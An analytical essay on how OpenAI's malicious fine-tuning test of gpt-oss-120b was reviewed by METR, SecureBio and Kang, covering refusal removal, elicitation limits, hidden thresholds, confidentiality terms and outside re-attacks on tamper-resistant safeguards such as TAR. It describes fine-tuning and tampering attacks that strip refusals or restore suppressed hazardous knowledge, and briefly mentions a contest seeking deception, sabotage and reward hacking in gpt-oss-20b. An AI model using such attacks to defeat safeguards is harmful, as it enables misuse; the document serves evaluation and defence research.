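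METR also urgently asked OpenAI to report how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI added results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, and confirmed that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question, so leftover safety training can't explain its low score on that test. The paper reports a 0.7% refusal rate for o3 in cybersecurity, low enough for OpenAI to use the ordinary version of o3 as its comparison there.

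METR also asked for plots showing how scores change when a model gets more computing power or more attempts at a question. If scores keep rising, an attacker willing to pay more could do better than the published figure. In biology, OpenAI supplied such a plot only for the tacit knowledge test. It supplied none for ProtocolQA, the biology test METR cared about most, because its method of voting among copies of the model works on multiple-choice questions but doesn't carry over easily to free-text answers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI provided the curves behind its estimate that the model would need hundreds of attempts.

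OpenAI's answer to METR's request about the threat model was less complete. METR asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed for attackers with few resources. OpenAI added a description of its attacker, who has a seven-figure computing budget and so doesn't fit that category, and left cost estimates for later. METR counts the request as implemented. Cost estimates wouldn't have changed any score, but they would have given readers some idea of how many people could afford the attack.

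### Three urgent recommendations OpenAI refused

OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations. None of these recommendations matches any of the six that METR marked as urgent, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One recommendation was to improve the scaffolding in all the tests by letting the model make several attempts at each task and keeping the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of these experiments and expected little from a full rerun. It had evidence for this in cybersecurity, where it had tried a version of the method and gained only a few points. It counted that trial as an adopted recommendation.

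OpenAI had much less evidence for biology. Voting on multiple-choice questions had not helped, but asking a model to pick the best of several written answers is a different method, and Wallace and colleagues list it among the techniques that might have improved performance. Both protocol tests are small, so several attempts at each question would have taken little compute compared with the training. The experiment also bore directly on the tests that kept gpt-oss below High, so this refusal has the weakest justification of the three.

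A reviewer also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds, saying it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. The company also said that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

Dropping ProtocolQA would have made the assessment stricter, because a High rating would have been easier to reach. OpenAI would have had a harder time using o3 as an example of a model below High, so the comparison with o3 would have been much weaker evidence that gpt-oss was below High too. TroubleshootingBench would have reduced this effect, since o3 also falls short there.

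I think OpenAI was right to keep ProtocolQA, because working out why an experiment failed is a real obstacle for a novice, and an imperfect test of that skill is better than none.

The reviewer's objection still has some merit. If the test covers only part of real troubleshooting, a model that fails it might help with the rest.

In the remaining recommendation, a reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how well an attacker could do by putting most questions to a stronger closed model and using an open-weight model only when the closed one refuses. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests, so there were few refusals for an open model to cover.

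That is correct, but it also shows that tests made of harmless questions can't measure this kind of misuse. OpenAI noted one exception, the long-form questions on creating a biological threat, which closed models do refuse, so it could have made the calculation for that test alone. Mueller and Donoughe list the combined use of several models among the problems SecureBio wants to work on in 2026.

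### SecureBio's direct tests

SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself, which made it the only one of the three reviewers with a second role. Wallace and colleagues report results on four of its benchmarks:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
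- The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology, here in its text-only version.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer, graded against rubrics.

SecureBio keeps these benchmarks private, except for the virology test, so their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

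According to the model card, SecureBio also gave the model long biological design problems and agentic tasks, and its staff probed it by hand (red-teaming). Across this work, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which had not been fine-tuned, but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

The two accounts differ on how gpt-oss compares with o3, probably because they cover different tasks. A model can match another on short questions but fall behind when it has to stay on track through a long task, which is a good reason to include red-teaming. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, automatically graded question sets made up about 50% of OpenAI's biorisk evaluations.

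METR reviewed the methodology, so it could point out flawed tests or gaps in the training data for OpenAI to fix. SecureBio tested the finished model and could discover that it was less dependable than o3 on long tasks, which a methodology review could not show. However, SecureBio's tests came too late to make the attack stronger.

The comparison with other open-weight models soon went out of date. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open-weight model available. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared after SecureBio had finished, and nobody ran them on its four benchmarks for the paper.

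The outside evidence on marginal risk is therefore less reassuring than OpenAI's conclusion. SecureBio found gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the best open model it tested, though the browser software used with DeepSeek added some uncertainty. Only OpenAI, in its own follow-up tests, found that the two newer models had caught up. SecureBio could have checked this without access to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, because it already had that model's scores and anyone can download the newer models.

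SecureBio has since tested other OpenAI models before release. In April 2026, it had a week's access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off, and found that the model exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's question-based tests. Under its current principles, SecureBio chooses its own methods, keeps some test questions secret from outsiders, and publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate. For gpt-oss, OpenAI presented SecureBio's findings in its own paper and in a single paragraph of the model card.

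## What the gpt-oss reviewers could not check

The gpt-oss review left some questions open because of the terms OpenAI set, and OpenAI could change those terms before its next release. Other questions would remain open in any review of a dangerous-capability test, however much the developer cooperated, because of the limits on what a test can prove.

### A failed attack and the best possible attack

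OpenAI's safety claim concerns the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that a realistic adversary could make. The company measured the most dangerous version it had managed to make itself:

measured capability = the best result among the attacks OpenAI tried

relevant capability = the best result among all the attacks a real adversary could find

If an adversary could do everything OpenAI did and more, the relevant capability is at least as high as the measured one, but the score doesn't show how much higher. Reviewers can narrow the gap between the two by proposing attacks that the developer overlooked and that raise the score. But many failed attacks don't prove that no better one exists. METR would have faced this limit even with its own copy of the model and unlimited time.

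Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider it a fundamental limit of evaluations that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best performance out of a model. They note that scores on many benchmarks keep rising even when the underlying model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some agentic tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they used. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore partly a claim about how the testers set up the test, a point that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a more theoretical paper, calls a commonplace.

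OpenAI has described its result in ways that seem to conflict. When the models came out, lead author Eric Wallace said the aim had been to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). In the cybersecurity part of the model card, after the capture-the-flag results, OpenAI wrote that its scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. In the biology part, OpenAI describes its testing conditions as designed to reach the model's upper-bound capabilities.

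Wallace's phrase makes sense for an attacker with fewer options than OpenAI had. The team used the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which most attackers lack. If OpenAI already tried everything an attacker could do, that attacker can't do better than OpenAI's best result.

The upper bound fails if an attacker thinks of something OpenAI didn't try, which doesn't necessarily take more money. A small team might have a collection of real software flaws to train on, or design better tools for the model. The weights also stay available, so attackers can use methods invented years after release. Wallace and colleagues could reasonably aim for an upper bound, but they had no way to show that they had reached it.

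The comparison with o3 doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High also depended on how well it had elicited o3's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators assessing the risk of human misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model, whereas those assessing the risk that a model pursues its own aims must also worry about abilities no human tester has found. This distinction helps OpenAI's case, because its claim about gpt-oss concerned misuse and so needed to cover only the attacks open to human adversaries.

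In the model card, OpenAI also quotes a more modest standard, that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Reviewers can judge whether a developer has met this standard because they can tell whether the developer left out an obvious attack. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly advise researchers to limit their claims to specific threat models, after case studies in which tests had made safeguards look more durable than they were.

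Developers can also leave a margin for error. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It recommends that independent reviewers read the elicitation record and transcripts of individual runs, much as METR read the o4-mini transcripts. Because fine-tuning can still miss hidden abilities, it suggests setting conservative thresholds, so that an attack somewhat stronger than the developer's would still leave the model short of real danger. A reviewer has to know the threshold to judge whether the margin is wide enough.

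### Thresholds that only OpenAI has seen

When METR found no clear criteria for a High rating in the published paper, it raised the matter again. According to METR, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. Pre-registration means writing down a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore couldn't check whether OpenAI had fixed the thresholds in advance, or whether gpt-oss had fallen below them.

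It is also unclear how much these thresholds bind OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, test results inform a rating that also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the people making that judgement can override a threshold, registering it in advance provides much less protection.

The baselines that OpenAI did publish don't settle whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss counts as High. On the tacit knowledge test, it scored between the two expert baselines, so whether it passed depends on which one counts. OpenAI calls the 80th percentile an "indicative threshold" for TroubleshootingBench, the set of questions about unpublished laboratory protocols. If OpenAI used the same percentile for the other tests, and the approximate expert score for the long-form questions, the model would have passed two of the four main biology tests and failed two. Outsiders don't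 know whether a model has to pass all four to count as High.

The size of the tests adds to the uncertainty. The comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench uses 52 questions, which are a small sample of all the questions that scientists could have written about failed experiments. A model may do better or worse than it deserves because of which questions happened to be included. If p is the share of all such questions that the model would answer correctly and n is the number on the test, about 95% of scores will fall within this distance of p:

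margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model exactly at the TroubleshootingBench threshold, p is 0.364 and n is 52, so the standard error is 0.067 and the margin is about 13 percentage points. Such a model could easily score anywhere between 23% and 49%. ProtocolQA has 108 questions and a higher baseline of 54%, which gives a margin of about 9 points, or a range from 45% to 63%. If OpenAI averages several answers to each question, the margins shrink somewhat, but this can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

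This formula, which depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples.

With Wilson intervals, the score that separates a High rating from a lower one on the 52 questions depends heavily on how a developer treats uncertainty. The table compares three possible rules, all using the 36.4% threshold.

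| Rule | Correct answers at which a model counts as High |
|---|---|
| High unless the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold | 13 of 52 (25%) |
| High if the score itself passes the threshold | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| High only if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold | 26 of 52 (50%) |

A model with 20 correct answers would be High under two of these three rules. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses any of them. The most cautious rule suits open weights best, because a developer can't undo a mistaken release.

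The threshold is also uncertain. Twelve experts took the test, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of roughly the best three or four, and a different twelve could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed that developers rarely give margins of error for question-and-answer tests. Wallace and colleagues did publish intervals, but for cybersecurity they calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles. These intervals account for random variation between attempts but not for variation from the choice of challenges. They are also 90% intervals, although Wallace and colleagues label them 95%.

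OpenAI has given no public reason for keeping the thresholds to itself, and reviewing its method didn't require it to. METR acknowledges that fixed thresholds are hard to maintain when a developer adds new tests. TroubleshootingBench was new, and OpenAI couldn't have calculated its expert baseline before experts had taken it. That may explain why OpenAI published no threshold for this test in advance, but not why it declined to show METR the thresholds it says it had.

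### What the terms of the review left out

OpenAI's limit of 14 business days ruled out some of the most serious ways to strengthen the attack, though a developer preparing a release has good reason to ask for advice it can act on quickly.

Some of the improvements that Wallace and colleagues thought possible, such as further training on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out, would probably have taken longer than the deadline allowed, and attackers have no such deadline. A reviewer who considered the filtered text the most important gap could have found that recommending this training was out of scope.

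OpenAI also controlled the release date. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a blog post published three days after the release, thezvi recalls that the company had already delayed the models. More time for the review would have meant another delay, which is a drawback, but the weights can't be taken back once they are released.

The scope of the review also narrowed while it was under way. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines covered mitigations (measures to reduce the danger) along with elicitation and tests. Under the final terms, reviewers could advise OpenAI on measuring the danger but not on reducing it. METR's one recommendation on mitigations, which it marked as low priority, dates from the earlier version.

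The review also didn't cover AI self-improvement, another capability OpenAI tracks. The experiments left it out because OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far below High there. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which is probably more relevant to self-improvement than to biology. OpenAI's reason for leaving it out was plausible, but METR's review doesn't provide outside support for that reason.

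Excluding better-resourced actors matters more. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then releases the new weights for others to use. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether this would be dangerous, because such a company has more resources than the attacker in the threat model.

The start-up needn't intend any harm. If it publishes its improved model, an attacker can download it for free and then remove any refusals, which costs less than improving the model. A limit on the attacker's own budget therefore doesn't limit how capable a model the attacker can get.

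OpenAI could reply that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk because the start-up might equally build on Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2. That argument about marginal risk would need evidence about which models such companies prefer, and a model that fits on one graphics processor may attract them. Either way, the question of absolute risk remains, and the reviewers weren't asked to look into it.

They also didn't consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Expertise in testing methods would not have settled that question, which involves weighing quite different benefits and harms. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%. He guessed that the release might cause around 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but save more lives in the longer term. These are rough personal estimates, and someone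 with different guesses could reach the opposite conclusion.

thezvi opposed the release for another reason. Competitors, especially in China, could train their own models on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes out and so narrow the gap with American developers. No test of the model's biology or hacking skills would have detected this effect.

### Confidentiality, approval and payment

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to send its public statement to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. Its draft had mentioned differences between an earlier version of OpenAI's paper and the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of unpublished drafts confidential.

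The deleted reference was in METR's discussion of the thresholds for High. Readers therefore can't know whether OpenAI's draft said more about its criteria than the published paper does, said something different, or differed only trivially. METR handled this well by disclosing that it had removed something and roughly what it concerned, since outsiders would not otherwise have known that the draft and the paper differed.

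Some confidentiality is unavoidable. The reviewers saw descriptions of the training data and transcripts from a model whose refusals OpenAI had removed, and publishing all of it could help attackers. OpenAI also has commercial secrets, and without a nondisclosure agreement it would probably have shared less. But protecting such details doesn't require the power to approve everything an assessor writes.

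In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It calls them illustrative, so METR's own agreement may differ. Under the published terms, assessors may use their work for research, publication and teaching if the use is non-commercial and reveals no confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also review any publication beforehand and approve it in writing.

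The agreement defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work, the terms of the agreement, and the output of any OpenAI model that isn't public when the assessor wants to publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b but not its maliciously fine-tuned versions or the fine-tuned o4-mini whose transcripts METR read. Under these terms, an assessor who thought a transcript showed weak elicitation couldn't publish it as evidence without permission.

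Another clause ends confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. If METR's agreement contains this clause, most of what it learned before the August 2025 release will no longer be confidential by August 2027. The information could still help outsiders judge the method two years after the release decision, but OpenAI could claim that details of its training are trade secrets.

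OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause in the excerpts doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline. Assessors have to trust OpenAI not to withhold approval for other reasons. OpenAI seems to have been restrained with METR, whose report on GPT-5 went through a similar process without any change to its conclusions. But readers of a published report can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher one.

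The excerpts allow an assessor to disclose information when a law or court order requires it, as long as the assessor tries to limit the disclosure. They contain no similar exception for an assessor who voluntarily warns a regulator about a danger. The contracts might include one elsewhere, but it would be odd to leave it out of excerpts meant to show how open the arrangement is.

The financial terms are less troubling. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, directly or through subsidies such as credits for using its models, and some decline. Its rule that payment never depends on the result removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. But OpenAI chooses its assessors, so an organisation that depends on its money or on access to its unreleased models still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Declining payment solves only part of this problem, because access may be worth more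 to a research organisation than the fee.

### Could outsiders have run the attack?

The reviewers did not train a model themselves because, according to OpenAI, few outsiders have the infrastructure and expertise to learn much about the worst case that way.

This argument doesn't fit well with OpenAI's threat model, which assumes an outside attacker who has just those things. If such attackers exist, outside testers who could do the same work should exist too, perhaps using computing power that OpenAI paid for. If hardly anyone outside the major companies could do it, the simulated attack was beyond most real adversaries. The result would then be more reassuring, but it would also be important to know what less well-equipped attackers could do, and outside testers would be well placed to find out.

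OpenAI might answer that the dangerous attacker is a state, and that no non-profit can match a state's resources. That would be a good reason for OpenAI to run the strongest attack itself, but not to be the only one running an attack.

The results weaken the argument further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. Neither seems to depend on rare infrastructure, so an outside team could probably have reproduced much of the gain on a modest budget.

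OpenAI couldn't have been sure of this before it ran the experiment, so the more expensive training was worth trying. But the reviewers received early results from o4-mini before the main experiment, so OpenAI may have had some idea by then of where the gains came from. The final results show that a cheaper outside attack would have been informative. In cybersecurity, even OpenAI's full effort produced only a small gain, so an outsider with a different approach might have had as good a chance of finding something new.

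The reviewers had to trust OpenAI's choice of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts, such as how strongly each training step changes the weights. Poor choices can make an attack fail even if the data and general method are good. OpenAI adopted a recommendation it lists as "fine-tuning performance verification", and says it consulted its own researchers about the best hyperparameters and changed them where necessary. A reviewer can ask for this check but can't confirm, without training the model, that the new settings were the best available.

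The model card says OpenAI engaged METR, SecureBio and Kang to "independently review and validate" the fine-tuning methodology. "Review" is accurate, but "validate" could suggest that outsiders had confirmed the method worked. METR describes its task more narrowly, as reviewing OpenAI's methods and results and recommending improvements.

OpenAI could have let outsiders test the fine-tuned cyber model without asking them to train it, as it did with SecureBio in biology, where it reported its most worrying results. The model card has a section on outside biology tests but none on outside cybersecurity tests. Kang could comment on how OpenAI trained and tested the cyber model, but OpenAI's published account doesn't describe anyone outside the company trying it on new challenges.

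On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a three-week public competition with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, entrants were asked to look for problems such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without really doing the task. The judges came from several labs, including OpenAI. The competition was useful, but it tested the smaller model's own misbehaviour rather than how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, and it came too late to influence the decision to release either model.

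### What the reviewers thought of the conclusion

Greenblatt praised OpenAI's choice of expert reviewers and its use of their feedback, and he also wanted to know what they thought of the overall interpretation of the results. He guessed that they were mostly happy with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had adopted their recommendations. But he didn't think the tests ruled out a High rating, and he was unsure whether the reviewers thought they did.

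Greenblatt also described the attack differently from OpenAI. OpenAI called it "robust fine-tuning" that used its field-leading training software. Greenblatt said he was uncertain about its quality, but thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of effort, because it hadn't done much research specifically on eliciting biological abilities. Both descriptions could be right, since excellent general-purpose software doesn't make up for a lack of specialised work. A reviewer who had seen the unpublished details could have given a useful opinion on this disagreement.

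thezvi summarised Greenblatt as mostly satisfied with the biology tests, and quoted similar praise from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Adler gave the company credit for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and publishing which recommendations it had adopted, though he didn't always follow its reasons. He also said that OpenAI had once committed to testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, had failed to keep the commitment, and had then quietly removed it. The gpt-oss reviewers could improve one test, but they had no say over whether OpenAI would run such a test again.

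METR's statement answers part of Greenblatt's question. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six of its urgent recommendations, but still had concerns about how OpenAI turned its definition of High into thresholds. METR did not say in the statement whether it agreed that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High. The model card contains the reviewers' recommendations and SecureBio's test results, but no reviewer's opinion on that question.

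METR couldn't have checked the rating against thresholds it hadn't seen. But OpenAI publicly defines High in biology, in general terms, as meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. The reviewers could have said whether they thought the evidence ruled that out, and how confident they were, without learning anything confidential.

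## When outsiders repeat a developer's fine-tuning test

The gpt-oss reviewers could read about OpenAI's attack, but none of them ran one. In another case, researchers published a safeguard in August 2024 that was meant to survive fine-tuning, along with the results of their own attempts to break it. That December, an outside team reran some of those attacks and broke the safeguard.

These researchers tested tamper-resistance, whereas OpenAI tested capability. But both kinds of test share a weakness, which is that the developer's claim looks better when its own attack fails.

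### A safeguard attacked by its own authors

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The team applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, to suppress weapons-related knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities.

They measured that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Random guessing would score about 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on biosecurity.

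TAR begins by suppressing the knowledge with a simpler technique. It then simulates an attacker over and over. Each simulated attack fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The training procedure measures how much the attack achieved and changes the original weights so that it would have achieved less. In simplified form, it minimises

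λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the suppressed knowledge, and L_retain is low if the model has kept its other abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these goals.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model in 26 ways for biosecurity and 24 ways for each of the other subjects. The attacks varied the data, batch size and other training settings, and most ran for 500 steps. The model's biosecurity score rose from 28.1% before the attacks to an average of 35.2% after them. Scores for models protected by four other methods rose to between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced the biosecurity version's accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

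The team also reported that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and against some settings unlike those in the simulated attacks. This is unsurprising for a defence trained on a sample of attacks. The same people chose both the simulated and the test attacks, so any attack they hadn't thought of was likely to be missing from both.

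### The same attacks, run five times

Qi et al., a team from Princeton and Google, ran three of the original attacks on the public TAR model with the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. These figures fell within the range of Qi et al.'s own results, so the original team had not misreported anything. But for each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

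An attacker needs only one successful run. If each run independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − (1 − q)^5, or 83% when q is 30%. A developer who runs such an attack once will usually see it fail, and can honestly report a failure that an attacker would overcome by trying again.

Qi et al. found the same problem in RepNoise, another team's safeguard that tries to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful questions. The RepNoise code had turned off shuffling of the training examples. When Qi et al. turned shuffling on and changed nothing else, at some settings the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

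After repeating the original tests, Qi et al. changed the attacks. Replacing the original teams' training software with a widely used standard package made the attacks more reliable, as did a modest change to the training settings. Qi et al. chose that change after studying TAR, which they suspected worked largely by making the first steps of an attack unstable. An attacker who noticed this could plan around it. Throughout, they used only fine-tuning, the type of attack both safeguards were supposed to resist.

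OpenAI is less exposed to the software problem because it attacked gpt-oss with the training software it uses for its own reasoning models. But its published margins of error for cybersecurity don't measure how much the scores would have changed if it had trained the model a second time.

### What the averages and scores left out

In the version of the TAR paper that Qi et al. examined, the main results were averages over 28 attacks. Twenty of the biosecurity attacks used variations of one method on the same dataset. Only two used the parameter-efficient method that both teams found could get past TAR.

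Averaging can hide a serious failure. Suppose that two of 28 attacks bring a model back to 70% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is about 28%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. Qi et al. recommend emphasising the worst case for this reason.

Qi et al. also found problems with what the benchmark measured. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person pick out its answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

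Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found biology material in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and released a corrected version. This version no longer had the problem with the chat format, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and complied with more harmful requests on general topics.

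Perhaps the most important finding was that fine-tuning on data without weapons-related material also restored much of the suppressed knowledge. If the knowledge had been removed, unrelated training shouldn't have brought it back. Qi et al. concluded that methods described as "unlearning" may leave the information in the model and only make it harder to reach.

Tamirisa and colleagues later revised their paper. Qi et al. had quoted it as claiming resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and tests against 28 attackers. The revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and tests against 26 attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues cite the re-examination and thank several of the researchers who did it, so the outside test probably contributed to the narrower claim. The revised results are still averaged over attacks and over three repeats of each, which can hide a single successful run.

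Qi et al. could re-examine the method because Tamirisa and colleagues had published the protected model and their code. Qi et al. also consulted Tamirisa's team to check that they were using the method correctly. They could therefore change one thing at a time and see which change mattered.

### Attacking the prompt and attacking the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also tested TAR alongside seven other unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the WMDP biology questions. They ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or its internal signals while it processes a question.

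The table gives biology scores for the unprotected model and three of the methods. Representation rerouting and ELM are two other ways of suppressing knowledge. The last column shows results on a test of open-ended answers, and these results also reflect how fluently the model writes.

| Safeguard | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Open-ended answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
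| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering brought back almost everything that representation rerouting had suppressed. A developer who tested the method only with prompts would have seen a rise of two points and thought the safeguard nearly perfect. The study also found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

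TAR looks much stronger in this table than in the tests by Qi et al., whose best runs exceeded 60%. The two teams may not have attacked the same model, because Che and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR as well as testing the public one, and reported whichever version best combined suppression with general ability. The two teams also used different attack settings. Outside tests can also be too weak, and a reader who had seen only this one would have overestimated TAR's resistance. Che and colleagues found that their TAR models often struggled to write fluently, which casts doubt on TAR's usefulness.

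The study is relevant to closed models too. The success of tampering attacks tended to predict how well prompt attacks worked on the same model, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt did. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might draw out. This supports OpenAI's decision to fine-tune gpt-oss, though the study looked only at recovering knowledge a model already had, while OpenAI also tried to add new skills.

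### A test that states its budget

No team can try every attack, but a developer can state which attacks its safeguard withstood. Qi et al. compare this with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it is limited to those conditions and doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever open the safe.

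*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable figure for a different kind of safeguard. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed biology text related to possible threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, reasoning that a model can't easily recover knowledge it never acquired.

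They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Unlike models protected with TAR, they didn't regain the knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on unrelated text, which suggests that the filtering had kept most of that knowledge out.

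Readers can judge this claim because they know how much fine-tuning the team did. O'Brien and colleagues call the budget "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. The seven-figure budget in OpenAI's threat model is at least 5,000 times larger, although gpt-oss-120b is a much bigger model and each step would cost more. The writer knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking safeguards grows with model size.

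The comparison with safes is also imperfect because a burglar has to finish before the guards arrive, while an attacker who has downloaded a model can work on it without interruption.

Data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker who wanted truly hazardous material would need expertise that is harder to obtain. The team acknowledges that little is known about how the effort spent collecting such data affects the strength of the attack. A budget in steps and tokens is therefore incomplete, because the same number of tokens could do more damage if an expert had chosen them.

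In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also tested their own method, and they report the mean and spread of four fine-tuning runs rather than only the worst. But they looked for the method's failures and published them. Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information in the prompt. They also released the models and code, so others can continue the attack.

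The team also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a score in the forties doesn't necessarily show much knowledge. This weakens the evidence from the early TAR model's 45% in the chat format, but not from the runs above 60%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together.

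Later researchers have questioned whether a single number of steps is the right measure. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, not only at the start and end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals more easily than they can fine-tune it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

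### Has anyone repeated the gpt-oss test?

No outside team appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss-120b with a comparable budget. Nor does any appear to have published a test in which it fine-tuned the model itself and measured the model's dangerous capabilities. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. Lack of access to the original model doesn't explain this, since Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month.

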